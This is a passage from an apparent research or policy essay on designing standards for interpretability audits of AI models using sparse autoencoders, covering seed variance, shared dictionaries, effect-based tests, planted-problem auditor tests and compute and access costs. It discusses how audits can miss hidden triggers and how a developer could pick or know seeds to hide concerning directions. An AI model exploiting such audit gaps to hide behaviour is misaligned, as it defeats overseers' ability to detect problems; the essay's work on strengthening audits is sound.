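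But this kind of agreement is no evidence that the finding is valid, because a procedure that answered no to every question would also produce it. Suppose the model does use a certain direction, and 75 per cent of seeds give a dictionary that contains it. Two auditors with separate seeds both miss the direction about 6 per cent of the time. They disagree 37.5 per cent of the time, which lets the regulator see that something is uncertain. If the standard prescribes one seed, the chance that both auditors miss the direction rises to 25 per cent, and they never disagree, so the regulator loses that warning. Each auditor is right as often as before, so in ISO terms the variance is zero but the trueness has not improved.

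Prescribed settings can hide errors in the same way. Two auditors who both used an L1 crosscoder would agree on many false chat-only concepts. The shared seed of the Gemma Scope SAEs is a milder case of this problem.

A developer could also manipulate the audit if it chose the seed or knew it in advance. For a direction with $p = 0.75$, a developer that could choose the seed would need four attempts on average to find a dictionary without a match. A developer that knew the prescribed seed could adjust the model until the resulting dictionary showed nothing of concern. To prevent this, the regulator could draw the seed at random after the developer has committed to final weights. Both auditors would still miss anything absent from that one dictionary.

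### Supplying one dictionary to everyone

A standards body could also train one dictionary for each model and give it to every auditor. It could spend the whole budget on one long, carefully checked run and have several experts review the labels. A finding about latent 4,112 would then mean the same thing in every report. A shared dictionary is most useful for claims that something is present, because any auditor can test the same latent on new text.

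Auditors could still use the dictionary differently, as the *AuditBench* agents did with their shared SAE. The greater danger is that the dictionary's gaps would affect every auditor. If it has no latent that fires on a hidden trigger, additional searches of it would add little.

The developer has the weights and computers needed to train the dictionary, but it would then know the dictionary's gaps and could benefit from them. Further training can also change the model's activations and leave the dictionary out of date, so someone would have to check after every update that the latents still fire on the same things. Building the dictionary from latents that recur across several runs would make it less dependent on a single seed, but would tend to drop rare latents.

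### Reporting how often a finding recurs

A standard could require auditors to measure seed variation rather than eliminate it. Each auditor would train a set number of dictionaries with different seeds and report how many contained a match for a given latent, for example 17 of 20. A reader could then distinguish a latent that appears with nearly every seed from one that appeared by chance.

The number of runs determines how closely two such reports should agree. At $p = 0.75$, the standard error is 0.13 with 11 runs, so two auditors' percentages could easily differ by 30 points. With 95 runs, it is 0.044, and the difference should rarely exceed 12 points. More runs also make negative results more informative. If none of 20 dictionaries contains a match, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the reappearance probability is below about 14 per cent.

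That bound applies only to dictionaries trained the same way. Absorption and gaps in the training text can affect all 20 runs alike, so a finding that recurs in every run can still be a product of the method.

Auditors could vary the settings as well as the seed, using a fixed list of dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and texts, but the reported frequency would then depend on what is on the list. Adding five more web collections, for example, would make chat data seem less important even though the model had not changed. Auditors should instead report results for each setting separately, so that readers can see whether the latent is missing at random or only when the dictionary is small. If the standard fixes only one setting, it should be the one that most affects the verdict, though in Mahale's circuit study this only reduced disagreement from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent.

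### Judging effects or subspaces instead of latents

Two dictionaries can divide the same part of activation space along different axes, so a standard could require auditors to compare the effect of removing that whole part. Suppose a model's answer depends on the direction $(1,0)$ in some plane. One auditor's dictionary has latents along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the other's has latents along $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$. If each auditor removes the activation's component along their first latent, the first eliminates the whole effect and the second eliminates only half of it. If each removes everything in the plane, both eliminate the whole effect. They would then agree that the answer depends on this plane, even though they disagree about which latent is responsible.

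In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) claim to have found this combination of unstable latents and stable effects. They studied small networks trained to solve equations from physics, such as the one for how heat spreads. Independent solutions of these equations show which physical quantities a latent ought to track. They trained three networks on each of six problems and three SAEs on each network, each with 512 latents for a layer of 128 neurons.

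The dictionaries hardly matched across SAE seeds. The average cosine under one-to-one matching was between 0.33 and 0.37, and only 1 to 2 per cent of latents reached 0.7. Random vectors of the same number and dimension would have an average best cosine of about 0.27, so the agreement is only slightly better than chance. We would expect a low match rate because, on average, between 77 and 141 latents were active at a time, and in 128 dimensions many different combinations of that size can rebuild the same activation.

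Even so, some latents closely followed known quantities, with the best correlation averaging between 0.68 and 0.94 depending on the problem. Patil and colleagues removed these latents and measured how concentrated the resulting change in the network's output was, using the smallest area that contained 80 per cent of it. They report that this concentration was stable even though the latents were not, and conclude that it is a property of the network rather than of a particular SAE.

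Their experiment does not show that two auditors would agree. The claimed stability is across separately trained networks, and the interventions used only the first of each network's three SAEs. Nobody would know from these results whether the other two give the same map of effects, although testing it would be easy. The measure also reveals less about the network than it seems to. The output is a linear function of the layer they examined, so removing latent $k$ at position $x$ and time $t$ changes it by

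$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\, W_{out} d_k$$

Because the factor $W_{out} d_k$ is the same everywhere, the effect is concentrated exactly where the latent fires. Any other output weights would give the same concentration, unless they cancelled the latent completely.

The paper's discussion of its results also counts four of the six problems as successes even though, by the definition in its method, the chosen latents had less concentrated effects on those four than similar control latents did. The study is good evidence that matching latents can fail badly, but much weaker evidence that judging effects would prevent such failures.

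Other results in language models are more encouraging. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, found that unstable latents from different runs lie in recognisably the same region. But a region can be too large for a useful verdict. In GPT-2 the unstable latents filled more than half of the dimensions, and removing that much of the activation would disrupt almost any behaviour. A standard would have to limit the number of dimensions and compare the effect of removing them with that of removing a random subspace of equal size. It would also have to specify what replaces the removed activations and how to measure the result, since circuit researchers have shown that both choices can change the score.

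### Testing the auditors on planted properties

A regulator could let auditors choose their own methods and test the auditors instead. Before auditing a real system, an auditor would examine some models in which the test's organisers had planted a problem and some in which they hadn't. This is the only one of the five designs that directly measures how often an auditor is right, since the organisers know the answers. It also lets auditors adopt better tools without waiting for a committee to revise the standard.

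The test must include clean models, because otherwise an auditor who always reports a problem would pass. An auditor would have to examine 29 models with planted problems and miss none to show with 95 per cent confidence that they find at least 90 per cent of such problems ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$). Showing that they raise false alarms less than 10 per cent of the time would take 29 clean models with no false alarms. In Anthropic's auditing game, each of the four teams examined one model, far fewer than this test would require.

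*AuditBench* has more models, but each behaviour appears in several of them, so an auditor who has learned to find one behaviour has an advantage on every model that shows it. The organisers would also have to keep making new test models, because auditors would learn from the old ones and might share what they learned.

The main uncertainty is whether a good score on planted problems transfers to unknown ones, because planted problems may be unusually easy to find and are always ones that somebody has already thought of. Passing such a test would be good evidence that an auditor can use the tools competently, but much weaker evidence that the auditor's clean report on a commercial model can be trusted.

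### What the written procedure must specify

These designs work better in combination. A standard could fix most settings, require several seeds, test whether the result affects the model's answers, and accept only auditors who had passed a test on planted problems. For an audit based on SAEs, the procedure would have to cover at least the following:

| Item | What the procedure must fix |
|---|---|
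| Question | The exact claim to test, and the permitted verdicts, including "inconclusive" |
| Model | The version of the weights, the layers and the token positions |
| Text | Sources, chat format, number of tokens, and any added examples of the behaviour |
| Dictionary | SAE design, sizes, sparsity and how it changes during training, learning rate |
| Stopping rule | A test of whether the decoder vectors still change between runs, since reconstruction levels off too early |
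| Seeds | How many, who draws them and when, and whether they control the order of the data as well as the starting weights |
| Reference direction | The labelled examples and the formula behind it |
| Matching | Encoder, decoder or both, the threshold, and the score expected by chance |
| Effect on the model | What to remove, what replaces it, the prompts, and how to average the results |
| Controls | A randomly initialised model, and a planted feature that the method should find |
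| Decision | The number of runs and the size of effect that each verdict requires |
| Report | Every run, including those that failed or found nothing |

An audit based on circuits needs different entries for some of these, such as how to corrupt the prompts, how to score edges and what score threshold to use for keeping them.

A standard could fix a value for every setting without those values being correct. No experiment has established the correct dictionary size or L0 for a large model, so a committee that picked 65,536 latents would be choosing a convention. Where the evidence does not favour one value, the procedure could list several and allow a yes or no only if the verdict is the same for all of them. More audits would then be inconclusive, which would accurately reflect what the auditor knows.

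Vague wording can undermine an otherwise precise standard, as it undermined parts of the checklist that Bai and colleagues gave their evaluators. An interlaboratory trial of the draft procedure could reveal such problems. Several groups would receive the same weights and instructions and work independently. If each group also repeated the audit with new seeds, the organisers could separate the variance between groups from the variance between seeds and decide whether to ask for more runs or rewrite the instructions.

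### Compute and access on frontier models

Most of the experiments behind such a standard used small models, on which repeated runs take little time. Training 11 TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M's activations takes less than two hours, at about nine minutes each.

The computation needed to audit a frontier model depends on details that developers rarely publish, but it can be estimated roughly. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and its activations have 16,384 entries. Running it takes about 200 billion operations per token (two per parameter). Training an SAE with a million latents takes about 12 operations per latent and activation entry, or another 200 billion per token. If the auditor runs the model once and trains 11 SAEs on the same activations, a billion tokens require about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, this takes around 1,700 hours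 on one GPU, which is feasible for an audit. Covering 100 layers would take about 150,000 hours. Code that skips inactive latents would reduce both figures, but trying several dictionary sizes would increase them.

Comparing whole dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm could take more compute than training them, whereas checking a dictionary for one reference direction takes only one inner product per latent. A standard that requires specific checks therefore takes less compute to apply than one that requires auditors to determine whether two dictionaries are the same.

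Access may be harder to arrange than computing power. An auditor who trains an SAE needs activations for hundreds of millions of tokens, which requires more access than collecting answers to a few thousand prompts. For the model in this example, the activations of one layer on 500 million tokens fill about 16 terabytes at two bytes per number. The developer is unlikely to hand over that much internal data, so the auditor would probably have to run code on the developer's machines. Both auditors would also need the same level of access.

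Apollo Research (2026) notes that several companies have voluntarily given some outside evaluators access to models before release. The European Commission's chapter goes further by requiring signatories to provide adequate time and enough computing power for reruns. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. But it requires access to activations only "as appropriate", and tells signatories to weigh the security risks of deeper access. It also exempts them from outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. An auditor without the activations can only query the model or rely on the developer's own dictionary, including any gaps in it.
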